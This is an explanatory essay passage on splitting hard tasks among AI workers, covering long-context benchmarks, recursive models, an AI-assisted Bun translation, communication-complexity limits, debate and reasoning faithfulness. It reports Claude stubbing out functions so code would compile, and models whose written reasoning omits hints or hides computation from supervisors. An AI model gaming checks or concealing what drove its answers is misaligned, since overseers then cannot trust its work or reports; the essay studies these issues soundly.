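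### Claims about whole novels

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could use an entire novel. Readers wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels they had read, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024. Each pair had a true claim and a similar false one. A model received the book and one claim at a time, and it earned credit only if it judged both claims correctly, so guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs.

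The best model, GPT-4o, got 55.8% of its pairs right. It judged about 77% of single claims correctly, while other readers of the books agreed with 97% of the labels.

Claude 3 Opus accepted the false claim that none of the writers on a train in a murder mystery had gone on an excursion. It cited a passage implying that the writers had stayed behind for a festival event. But one passenger who went on the excursion was also an accomplished writer. To recognise the mistake, a reader has to connect the excursion with what the book says about her elsewhere.

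For 121 of the pairs, readers also recorded how much of the book someone would need to read to check the claims. Karpinska and colleagues compared models given the whole book with a version of GPT-4o given only excerpts from a keyword search.

| What the claims depend on | Share of pairs | Six models, whole book | GPT-4o, 5 excerpts | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% | 46.7% | 73.3% |
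| A longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% | 22.9% | 45.8% |
| The whole book | 47.9% | 41.6% | 25.9% | 41.4% |

With five excerpts, GPT-4o did no better than guessing unless the evidence fit in one or two sentences. It improved on every kind of claim with 50 excerpts, which covered about 17% of a typical book. Only about 15 pairs depended on one or two sentences, so the figures in that row are imprecise.

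However, reading more did not always help. On collections of short stories, Claude 3 Opus did up to 44.5 percentage points worse when given the whole collection than when given only the story the claim was about. These models are several generations old, so these failures from 2024 don't show what current models can do.

### Finding a planted contradiction

Ahuja and colleagues put contradictions into short stories so they would know where each one was. They chose a fact from the first act and had a language model rewrite the story as if the fact were false. Then they joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. At least three people checked each altered story, and the researchers kept 207 altered stories and 207 unaltered ones.

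A model earned a point for correctly saying that a story had no flaw. If the story did have one, the model had to identify at least one sentence on each side of the contradiction. The scores below are averages, so 1 is perfect.

| Method | Short stories, 731 words on average | Longer stories, 2,703 words on average |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "no flaw" | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Compare every pair of sentences | 0.04 | 0.00 |
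| o1, an OpenAI model | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second model checking its answers | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Nine English students, on 50 of the stories | 0.68 | Not tested |

The students didn't do very well either, even though they could read a whole story in a few minutes. They mostly missed details, while the models more often misunderstood what they had read, for example by treating a character's bluff as a contradiction. A tree of workers therefore doesn't have to be perfect to match a careful reader.

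Comparing sentences in pairs is the most direct way to split this task, and it failed almost completely. "The king had no children" seems to contradict "The king's daughter wept", but both can be true if she was born between the two events. A story with 40 sentences has 1,560 ordered pairs, so a checker that wrongly flags one pair in a hundred would report about 16 contradictions in a story that has none. The checker here was a small model that saw only the two sentences. A more capable worker who could ask what happened in between might do much better, but she would need more of the story.

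More thinking time didn't help much. The score of o3-mini, another OpenAI model, fell from 0.52 to 0.47 when its reasoning grew from fewer than 1,000 tokens per story to more than 5,000. The researchers noticed that reasoning models often kept pursuing a mistaken suspicion. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

### Losing track of a long text

Models can also fail at questions that need only counting. *Oolong* (2025) tests whether they can answer questions about totals in long texts. In one of its tasks, a model reads a long list of questions, sorts each one into a category, and reports how common the categories are. Each question can be categorized separately, but the answer depends on nearly all of them.

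GPT-5 scored 85.6% on artificial texts of about 8,000 tokens and 46.4% on texts of 128,000. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 90.9% to 62.4%. Reading the whole text at once is the problem here, so splitting it should help.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, describe the choice between splitting and reading everything as a trade between different errors. In their system, workers each read one piece of a text and a manager combines their answers. They write the system's score, as a fraction of the ideal score, as a product:

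$$\rho_{\text{system}} = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{aggregator}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}$$

The three factors measure different losses:

- *ρ* with the subscript *task* is the fraction that would remain if every worker wrote the best possible note about her piece and an ideal manager combined the notes. It is low when the pieces depend on each other.
- *ρ* with the subscript *aggregator* is the fraction that remains when the real manager replaces the ideal one.
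- *ρ* with the subscript *model* is the fraction that remains when the workers' real notes replace the perfect ones. It tends to fall as the pieces get longer and confuse the workers.

For example, if the three factors are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the system gets about 65% of the ideal score. Shorter pieces make the workers more accurate but may separate facts that belong together.

Xu and colleagues tested this on texts of 128,000 tokens. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024:

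| Task | Pieces of 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one entry in a long list | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Find, say, the fifth-smallest number | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Answer questions about a text | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Name a character hidden in a dialogue | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Splitting helped greatly with the lists, and even let weaker models beat GPT-4o, which scored 0.33 at finding the right number when it read the whole list. The exception was naming the hidden character, which requires working out how the speakers know each other. Accuracy there kept rising as the pieces got longer, and letting neighbouring pieces overlap by 1,000 tokens made no difference. This is weak evidence that no tree could do better, because the model got only 18% of the names right even with the whole text, and the manager couldn't ask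 the workers further questions.

The manager can also fail because the workers answered the wrong question. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number in a list. One worker has 1, 9 and 12, and another has 2, 8 and 15. If each reports her second-smallest number, the manager receives 9 and 8, but the correct answer is 2. In Xu and colleagues' system, a planner model generated instructions for each worker to report her two smallest numbers instead. This works because someone can specify in advance exactly what the manager will need, which a person summarising a detective novel can't do.

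### Letting the model choose the split

Long conversations and documents often exceed what a model can read at once, and many AI systems respond by repeatedly summarising the earlier parts. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, object that this assumes some early details are safe to forget. They keep the text outside the model and let the model write programs to examine it:

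1. The system stores the full text as a variable in a programming environment. The model sees only basic information, such as the text's length and its first few words.
2. The model writes code to look at parts of the text or divide it up. The code can also send pieces to other copies of a model, with a question about each.
3. The system runs the code and saves the answers in new variables. It shows the model only a short extract of anything the code prints.
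4. The model decides what to do next and writes more code.
5. When the model stores something in a variable called "Final", the system returns it as the answer.

With one level of recursion, the copies answer their questions directly, and with more levels they can write programs and split their pieces further. This closely resembles the decomposition tree that Ought described, including the use of pointers to long documents.

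In the tests below, GPT-5 wrote the programs and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the questions about the pieces. In the pairs task, a version of *Oolong*, the answer depends on nearly every pair of lines.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Repeated summaries | One level of recursion | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find facts in a few of 1,000 documents | 0 (too long to read) | 70.5 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Answer questions about a codebase | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
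| *Oolong* categories | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| *Oolong* pairs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The pairs task had only 20 questions, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance. It also shows that comparing every pair doesn't have to take much computation. If a list has 1,000 lines, a model can label each line once, and ordinary code can then compare all 499,500 pairs of labels almost instantly. This works when the labels contain everything the comparison requires, but nobody has a set of labels that would let a program decide whether two scenes in a novel contradict each other.

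The model also has to divide the problem well. Zhang and colleagues found that the way a model first split the problem affected the final result, although models often recovered from a bad split. Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, made more programming mistakes. Adding a second level of recursion lowered its *Oolong* score from 48 to 26 because its copies made the same mistakes.

People could improve the splits by giving advice. On a set of problems made up of linked subproblems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% by itself, 50.6% when it could write programs and consult copies of itself, and 65.6% when the researchers also gave it hints about how to divide the problems. On the mathematics problems, it solved 26.0% by itself, 5.6% with programs and copies but no hints, and 32.0% with hints. The designers had built these problems from parts, so a good way to divide them existed.

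### Half a million lines in eleven days

A machine can check some global properties of a codebase. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how he used Claude to translate Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in 1,448 files. The work took 11 days in May 2026, with up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner estimated that three engineers would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he isn't a neutral observer.

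Before dividing up the files, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, and Claude recorded the decisions in a guide for all the workers. Other copies of Claude traced through the code to find out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and put the results in a shared table. Then, for each file, one copy wrote the translation and two others looked for mistakes.

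The reviewers saw the changed code but none of the writer's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer noticed that the code, which had compiled and looked plausible, would free a piece of memory while another part of the program was still using it. This local check was useful, but the reviewer had to know how the other part behaved.

One problem required a view of the whole codebase. Sumner wanted to divide the Rust version into about 100 packages that could compile separately, and packages can't depend on each other in a circle. A worker who sees only one package can't tell whether it is part of a circle, so Sumner had Claude decide where all the affected code should go and write this down before anyone moved it. The move exposed about 16,000 errors, which he could again divide among 64 copies of Claude.

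The *compiler*, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, found those errors. When one file calls a function in another, for instance, the compiler checks that the call passes the kind of data the function takes. It does many of the comparisons between distant parts that a novel's readers have to do themselves, but it can't check whether a function does anything useful. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced troublesome functions with empty ones until he changed the instructions.

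### What the tests could not check

Bun's tests covered much of what the compiler could not. On one operating system they made almost 1.4 million checks of the program's behaviour. They were written in TypeScript, so Sumner could run the same tests on both versions. He merged the translation only after it had passed all of them, with none skipped or deleted.

Users and developers still found 19 faults that the old version didn't have. In one, a copy of Claude had written a temporary value of 64 where the original code used 2,048 or more, with a comment saying that a later stage would supply the real value, but none did. As a result, Bun could store only about 270,000 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects reached the limit. Another fault came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. Zig always ran the instruction inside it, but Rust skipped the instruction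 in the version for users, so part of the program stopped updating properly.

The translation has worked well enough for wide use. Anthropic has included it in Claude Code, its programming tool, since June 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the Rust version in his own copy in July, before its regular release. This confirms that people were using it, but not that its code is easy to maintain.

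No test measured that. Sumner judged it by reading much of the old and new code side by side, and thought anyone who understood the original would understand the translation. He had deliberately kept the old design, so the workers never had to decide whether Bun should have a different one. A team writing a new program would have no original to copy and no finished set of tests. It might not learn that its design was poor until years later, when a simple change required editing fifty files.

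Pacing in a novel is also hard to judge from separate chapters, because the tension in a scene can depend on what happened earlier. Supervisors could ask a different worker to rate the tension in each chapter, and then look for a long flat stretch. But a scene in which a woman makes tea will bore a worker who doesn't know that a murderer is hiding in the kitchen. A summary of the earlier chapters would help if it mentioned the murderer. Giving each worker all the chapters before her own would be safer, but the worker with the last chapter would then have to read the whole book.

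## What limits on split computation can be proved?

Workers who each read only part of a book have to tell each other about the parts they have read. In 1979 the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how little two people, Alice and Bob, can say to each other and still correctly answer a question that depends on both their inputs, when each sees only their own. They can agree in advance on any rules for who says what. The *communication complexity* of the question is the number of bits they must exchange in the worst case. Yao put no limit on how long they think or how much they remember, so a minimum proved in his model holds however clever they are.

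### Comparing two files

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a file of *n* bits and want to know whether the files are identical. Alice can send Bob her whole file, and he can reply with one bit, so *n* + 1 bits are enough.

Alice and Bob need at least *n* bits if they can't risk a mistake. *Infinite Communication Complexity and KW Games* (2026) proves this with a *fooling set*, a collection of inputs that any shorter method would confuse. Here these are all the cases in which Alice and Bob have the same file. There are 2ⁿ such cases, but fewer than 2ⁿ conversations shorter than *n* bits. So for some two different files, *x* and *y*, Alice and Bob have the same conversation whether they both hold *x* or both hold *y*.

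If Alice now holds *x* and Bob holds *y*, Alice hears what she heard when both held *x*, so she gives the same replies. Bob hears what he heard when both held *y*, so he also gives the same replies. They have the same conversation a third time and wrongly conclude that their files are identical.

Alice and Bob can exchange far fewer bits if they accept a tiny risk of error. Alice treats her file as a number *x* and picks a random prime *p* below *n*². She sends Bob *p* and the remainder of *x* divided by *p*, which together act as a *fingerprint* of her file. Bob divides his own number, *y*, by *p* and says that the files are identical if he gets the same remainder.

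Identical files always pass this test. Different files pass only if *p* divides the difference between *x* and *y*. That difference is smaller than 2ⁿ, and every prime factor is at least 2, so fewer than *n* different primes can divide it.

For files of a million bits, Alice chooses from the roughly 37.6 billion primes below 10¹². Fewer than a million of them would give the wrong answer, so the chance of a mistake is less than

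$$\frac{10^6}{3.76 \times 10^{10}} \approx \frac{1}{37{,}600}$$

The prime and the remainder each take 40 bits, so Alice sends 80 bits instead of a million. For files of *n* bits, she sends about 4 log₂ *n* bits, so doubling the length of the files adds only four bits.

Supervisors could use fingerprints to check that two workers have the same version of a plan, but not to check whether two different documents contradict each other.

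### Conflicts between two halves of an archive

Suppose an archive could assert or deny any of *n* claims, such as "The ferry ran on 4 March." Alice has the half that asserts some of these claims, and Bob has the half that denies some of them. They want to know whether Bob's half denies any claim that Alice's half asserts. Mathematicians call this problem *set disjointness* because the task is to determine whether two sets have any item in common.

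*Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) gives a short proof that Alice and Bob need at least *n* bits if they must never make an error. The proof uses a "fooling set" of cases in which Bob's half denies exactly the claims that Alice's half leaves out. There are 2ⁿ such cases, and none contains a conflict. If two of them led to the same conversation, swapping Bob's halves between them would lead to that conversation too. Some claim is in only one of Alice's two halves, and Bob denies it in the case where Alice leaves it out. Pairing that half of Bob's with Alice's other half therefore creates a conflict, which they would miss because their conversation is the same as when there is none.

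Random choices don't help much with this problem. Alexander Razborov proved that even if Alice and Bob accept a small chance of error, the number of bits they exchange must still grow in proportion to *n*. A fingerprint can check whether two files are identical because any difference is likely to change the remainder. Here the two halves are supposed to differ, so different remainders wouldn't reveal a conflict, and a single conflict among a million claims would be easy to miss.

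If there are a million possible claims, the bound without errors is a million bits, or about 20,000 words of ordinary text. So no short summary of Alice's half could work for every archive Bob might have. Many real archives would be easier. If Alice's half asserts only 100 of the claims, she can list them for Bob in 20 bits each, or 2,000 bits in total.

Someone who had read both halves could also point out a conflict in twenty bits if there were a million claims, since that is enough to identify one of them, and Alice and Bob could each look it up. Nobody can show so briefly that there is *no* conflict, because the same fooling set rules this out. In a debate, the judge instead infers this when a debater who has read everything and wants to win fails to name a conflict.

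### Following a trail of references

How many times Alice and Bob can reply to each other also matters. Suppose they each have a million numbered documents. Alice's first document refers to one of Bob's, and they want to know whether Bob's document is signed. If Alice speaks first, she sends its number in 20 bits and Bob replies with one bit. If Bob has to send a single message before Alice answers, he doesn't know which document she is interested in, so he has to tell her whether each one is signed, which takes a million bits.

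In a longer version, called *pointer chasing*, Bob's document refers to another of Alice's, that one refers to another of Bob's, and so on. If they have a million documents each and Alice starts, they can follow ten references by sending ten messages of 20 bits, or 200 bits in total. *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (2025) proves that if Bob has to start and they can send only as many messages as there are references, any method that makes no random choices needs at least *n*/8 bits, where *n* is the number of documents each person has. With a million documents each, that is 125,000 bits.

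Random choices may reduce this, but not to anywhere near 200 bits when *n* is large. *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (2024) proves that if Alice and Bob send one message fewer than the number of references, *k*, the number of bits they need still grows at least in proportion to *n*/*k* + *k*. According to *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (2025), following the references one by one uses close to the fewest bits possible, even if Alice and Bob can exchange as many messages as they like.

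Suppose each worker summarises her piece only once, and a manager combines the summaries. If each fact determines where to look for the next, the summaries may have to be enormous. In Ought's tree, a worker can read one answer before asking her next question, so she can find each fact in turn with little communication. This takes longer, because each question has to wait for the previous answer.

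### Five possible messages

These results depend on Alice and Bob never seeing each other's input. Workers who can look back at any part of the input can do far more, even if they pass on only a few bits.

A line of workers can find out whether more than half of a million voters said yes, even if each worker looks at only one bit of the input and then passes on one of only five possible messages. Barrington (1986), in *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, proved this, refuting a conjecture by other researchers. The obvious method, passing along a running total, would require messages of about 20 bits. With five messages, the number of workers needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of voters. *Barrington's Theorem* (2008), a post on a computational complexity blog, describes the result as, in a sense, a way to count in constant space.

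The basic step finds out whether two facts, A and B, are both true. The message is a number from 1 to 5, and the workers use two rules for changing it:

- The first rule changes 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1.
- The second rule changes 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1.

The first worker applies the first rule if A is true, and the second applies the second rule if B is true. The third then undoes the first rule if A is true, and the fourth undoes the second rule if B is true. A worker whose fact is false passes the message on unchanged. If the message starts as 1, this is what happens:

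| A | B | After worker 1 | After worker 2 | After worker 3 | After worker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| True | False | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| False | True | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| False | False | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If either fact is false, the other pair of changes cancels out and the message returns to 1. If both are true, the changes don't cancel out, because the order in which the workers apply the two rules matters.

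Four workers together change the message much as one worker would. A designer can therefore replace A or B with the result of another group of four, and repeat this to build more complicated calculations. Each layer makes the line four times as long, so 20 layers take about a trillion workers. Cai and Lipton (1994), in *Subquadratic Simulations of Balanced Formulae by Branching Programs*, found a shorter construction that would take very roughly 80 billion.

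Jin-Yi Cai and Merrick Furst studied lines of more capable workers. Each worker sees the whole input and knows their own place in the line, but still passes on only a few bits. Such a line can solve any problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns.

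Vollmer's *A Generalized Quantifier Concept in Computational Complexity Theory* describes a version in which each worker's step is extremely simple. This version turns the problem into a tree of yes-or-no questions and replaces each node with 16 steps that rearrange five objects. Workers pass on the current order of the objects, which takes only seven bits because there are 120 possible orders. But ten of the 16 steps each need their own line of workers, so a tree with 20 levels needs more than 10²⁰ workers.

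So small messages alone don't make a hard problem impossible to split. But like the clerks, these workers run a program they don't understand. In the table above, a message of 1 after the second worker could mean that both facts are true or that neither is. Changing a few workers' instructions might reverse the result of the vote without anyone in the line noticing.

### A judge who checks one number

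Debate can solve the same class of problems with a judge who understands what she is deciding. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

If the judge works alone, she can solve only the problems in the class P. If an adviser gives her a solution to check, she can handle the class NP, which includes finding the factors of a large number. If two debaters take turns, and the number of turns grows polynomially with the size of the question, she can decide every question in PSPACE. The proof is short because mathematicians already knew that any such question can be turned into a game. The answer is yes if the first player can win whatever the second player does, so the debaters play the game and the judge checks who won.

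Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many are below 500. If she truthfully says 95, she is claiming that there are 74 between 500 and 1,000, when there are 73. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to divide it again. After about ten rounds, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. For all the numbers up to 2⁶⁰, which is more than a billion billion, they would need about 60 rounds. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test one number.

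Unlike the workers in Barrington's line, this judge can see why her last step settles the question. But the theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Bob needs that power to know which half contains the error. If he can't count the primes himself, he may challenge the wrong half and lose, as he would in the argument about the factors of a 200-digit number. The theorem also assumes that the judge follows her algorithm without making a mistake or falling for a misleading argument. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and didn't expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

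Later work reduces some of the computation and reading that debate requires. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which an honest player with limited computing time can still expect to do better than a dishonest opponent with no such limit. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if debate can decide a question, a judge can do so by looking at only a few places in the transcript, and the number of places grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The debaters still have to produce the transcript.

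### What a tree can do that Alice and Bob cannot

The lower bounds for Alice and Bob assume that each has a fixed part of the input and that the input is the worst case. Workers in a decomposition tree can divide the input differently and reread it as often as they need.

This makes the archive problem easy. Supervisors could divide the work by claim instead of by half, assigning one worker to each of the million claims. She would check whether one half of the archive asserts her claim and the other denies it, which takes only two bits. Other workers could then combine the answers in pairs, reporting a conflict if either answer indicated one. This would take about two million workers, but each would handle only two bits and understand exactly what she was doing. At least a million bits would still have to move from place to place, but no single worker would have to read them all.

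The hard part of working with a real archive is therefore getting it into this form. Someone must recognise that a ferry timetable and a report of church bells bear on the same claim. Communication complexity doesn't measure that difficulty, because it starts from a list of claims that everyone already understands.

The bounds matter more when supervisors can't rearrange the input. For example, two companies might refuse to show each other their records, or a designer might give each AI agent one section of a long text and let them exchange only short messages.

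### Agents that each hold part of a text

Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, studied this last arrangement. They divided a text of length *N* equally among *w* agents that could send each other one token at a time. Each agent was a simplified *transformer*, the type of neural network behind most language models. They compared the number of messages the agents needed with the number of steps that had to happen one after another.

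| Task | Example | Messages | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Find the number listed next to a name | A fixed number | A fixed number of steps |
| State tracking | Work out a position from a list of chess moves | In proportion to *w* | At most in proportion to *N*/*w* + log *w* |
| Reasoning in *k* steps | "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" (two steps) | In proportion to *k* | At most in proportion to *k* |

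Adding agents saves the most time on state tracking. Each agent works out the combined effect of its own moves, and the agents then combine these effects in pairs. If the text lists a million moves and 1,000 agents each take 1,000 of them, the time, *N*/*w* + log₂ *w*, is about 1,010, compared with a million for one agent. The total work doesn't fall, because one agent could always do each agent's part in turn.

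Questions like the one about George are less suited to teamwork. More agents can hold more facts, but they may not answer any faster, because nobody can look up the boss before finding out who the friend is. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues proved that the number of messages has to grow with *k*, using a problem in which two agents alternately hold instructions for rearranging five objects. They also proved that a team can't save time on any task without sending more messages as the task grows, because if a fixed number of messages is always enough, a single agent can already do the task in a fixed number of steps.

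Some problems take far more agents to solve by voting than by exchanging messages. Suppose each agent reads a whole row of *N* lights, thinks for a number of steps that grows with log *N*, and votes on whether the number of lights that are on is odd or even. For the vote to give the right answer, the number of agents would have to grow exponentially with some power of *N*. If each agent instead starts with one light and the agents combine their answers in pairs, *N* agents are enough in about the same time.

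The researchers then tried these methods with two of Meta's Llama models. On rows of 16 to 512 binary digits, the larger model was consistently more accurate when agents combined their answers in a tree than when eight agents read the whole row and voted. It also did better than a system in which one manager combined all the answers. On questions with 4 to 20 steps, looking up one fact at a time was generally more accurate than voting, especially on the longer questions, though voting sometimes did better on questions with only four steps. The researchers had written the rules for communication, so the agents never had to work out how to divide a task.

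Real agents also make mistakes, which the theorems ignore. Suppose each agent in a tree gets the parity of its inputs wrong with probability ε, and the mistakes are unrelated. Two mistakes cancel out, so the final answer is wrong if an odd number of agents are wrong. With *M* agents, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues calculate that the probability of this is

$$\frac{1 - (1 - 2\varepsilon)^M}{2}$$

Computing the parity of 256 digits with a tree that combines four inputs at a time takes 85 agents. If each agent is right 99% of the time, the tree is right only about 59% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. Parity is an extreme case because a single mistake anywhere reverses the answer. Giving each step to three agents and taking a majority vote would raise the tree's accuracy to about 97.5%, but only if the agents' mistakes are unrelated, and three copies of the same model may well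 make the same mistake.

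## What changes when the workers are AI models?

Copies of a model share its mistakes, but they also share everything it learned in training. Unlike Yudkowsky's one-day workers, a language model starts every task already able to use calculus, French and a good deal of medicine. A context limit restricts what the model can read during a task but doesn't take away this knowledge.

A tree of models can therefore succeed where a tree of people with the same limits would fail. A model may recognise an unusual disease from a one-paragraph summary, as an experienced doctor would, even though nobody has written down the doctor's rules. But it can't use information it doesn't receive, so a node that sees only the word *lapin* will still translate it as "rabbit". The improvement is in tasks that take a long time to learn, but on those tasks the step that decides the answer may be an intuition inside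 a single node, which the tree doesn't break down further.

### One rating in a drug trial

Suppose a hospital wants to know how likely it is that a new drug works, given one published trial with a good result. A model splits the question into five, and other copies of it answer them:

1. Did the trial compare the drug with a placebo? Yes.
2. Did the patients keep taking their pills? About 90% did in both groups.
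3. If the drug works, how likely is a result this good? 80%.
4. If it doesn't work, how likely is a result this good? 5%.
5. Before the trial, how plausible was it that this drug would work for this illness? 50%.

The first two answers give the top node no reason to discount the trial, so it combines the other three using Bayes' rule. If *p* is the answer to the fifth question and *P* is the final probability, then

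$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{0.80}{0.05} \times \frac{p}{1-p} = 16 \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With *p* at 50%, the drug has a 94% chance of working. Anyone can check the first two answers in the published paper, and a statistician can recalculate the next two. But nobody has explained the fifth, the node's rating for *p*, and the hospital's decision depends on it. If *p* were 5%, the drug's chance of working would be 46%, and if *p* were 2%, it would be 25%.

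A person with fifteen minutes and no training in pharmacology would probably have said she didn't know. That would have shown everyone where the tree was weak, whereas the model's number looks as reliable as the other four answers.

Supervisors could split the fifth question too. One node could look up how often similar drugs have worked, but another would have to decide which drugs count as similar. The success rate might be 5% among all drugs tried for the illness and 30% among those that act on the same protein, so the final probability would be either 46% or 87%, depending on the group chosen. Choosing the group also takes intuition, though of a narrower kind.

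### Early trees of model calls

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes programs that Ought built to answer questions about real drug trials. The simplest version picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and asked a language model to answer from it. To find out whether a trial had used a placebo, the developers added two longer methods. One asked the model about every paragraph and combined the answers. The other listed the groups of patients, asked whether any group's treatment looked like a placebo, and then asked whether the patients could have guessed which treatment they were getting.

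Accuracy on 48 new trials rose from 71% to 98%. The programs also got better at describing the placebo (from 25% to 65%, on only 20 trials) and at reporting how well patients had kept to their treatment (from 53% to 70%). But a simple search for words such as "placebo" scored 94% on the first question, so that question needed little reasoning.

The route through the groups of patients followed the developers' own reasoning, yet it contributed almost nothing. Whenever one node found a likely placebo, another judged that the patients might have been able to recognize it, and the route ended without a clear answer. The developers could trace this to a particular node because the program recorded every call. They also had the correct answers, so they knew when to look for a fault.

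Combining the answers to subquestions is a separate task from answering them. Reppert and colleagues cite a finding by Ofir Press and colleagues that models got about 40% of questions wrong even when they had answered all the subquestions correctly.

Splitting a question can also make a model's reasoning more *faithful*, meaning that the written steps reflect what produced the answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested an early version of Claude on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The model either reasoned in ordinary prose, wrote and answered subquestions in one continuous text, or answered each subquestion in a separate context.

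| | Ordinary prose | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed when researchers planted mistakes in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contained a misleading cue | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

Answering subquestions in separate contexts protected the model from misleading cues, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, because most of the contexts didn't include the cue. It also lowered accuracy by about four points. Writing subquestions without separating the contexts didn't protect the model.

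These tests measure whether the final answer depends on the steps, but not where a step came from. The tree for the drug trial would do well on the second test because a different plausibility rating would change its conclusion, but that result wouldn't help explain the rating.

### Work that leaves no text

A model can do a surprising amount of work inside one node without writing any of it down. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of relatively easy competition mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately. It solved 51% when he inserted meaningless text, such as "1 2 3", before the answer. The extra text gave the model more computation but no useful information, and a supervisor who read it would learn nothing about how the model had solved the problem.

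Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes estimating how much hidden reasoning a model's design allows by measuring the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that never passes through something people can read. Written messages between the nodes of a tree interrupt such a chain, but the tree doesn't shorten the part inside each node.

Models often write out their reasoning before answering, but they may settle on the answer first. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. They trained a small program, called a *probe*, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity at each point in the reasoning. They also interrupted the model's reasoning and made it answer immediately, and had another model read the text so far and judge whether the first model had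 settled on an answer.

On a test that mostly requires recall, the first two methods could identify the final answer long before the reader could. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from the first step to the last. One question was what people meant by "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader improved together, especially for DeepSeek-R1, so the models seemed to be working out their answers as they wrote.

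This is a problem for factored cognition, which tries to split hard questions into easy ones. If the pattern holds outside multiple-choice tests, the written reasoning at each node will be least informative when the split has succeeded. Larger versions of DeepSeek-R1 also reached their answers earlier than smaller ones on the recall test, so more questions may become "easy" in this sense as models improve.

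An early answer isn't necessarily wrong, and the text still contains some information. Changes of mind and sudden realisations were more than twice as common per step in responses where the probe's confidence was lower, so when a node writes that it has reconsidered, supervisors have some reason to believe it.

### Reasons that leave out the hint

Other researchers test a model's written reasoning by adding a hint to a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) found such mentions in only 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

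Young repeated the test with 12 open models and collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged it in 70% of these cases on average, ranging from 40% for one model to 90% for another. The kind of hint mattered as well:

| Hint | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
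| A tag next to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The exact rates aren't very reliable. Young found 75% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure, perhaps because his hints were blunter. Grading the same cases by a second method raised the overall average from 70% to 83%. But under every method, a substantial share of the explanations left out something that had changed the answer.

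A tree can make these omissions worse. In a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87% of their private reasoning but in only 29% of their final answers. If each node passes up only its final answer, people reading the messages will miss most of these admissions, so supervisors should keep the private reasoning too.

Supervisors can also control what information a node receives. If the node that rates the drug's plausibility is told that a famous hospital ran the trial, it may give a higher rating and then justify it with biochemistry. Supervisors could give it the drug and the illness but withhold the hospital's name and the trial's result.

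### A million moves without a mistake

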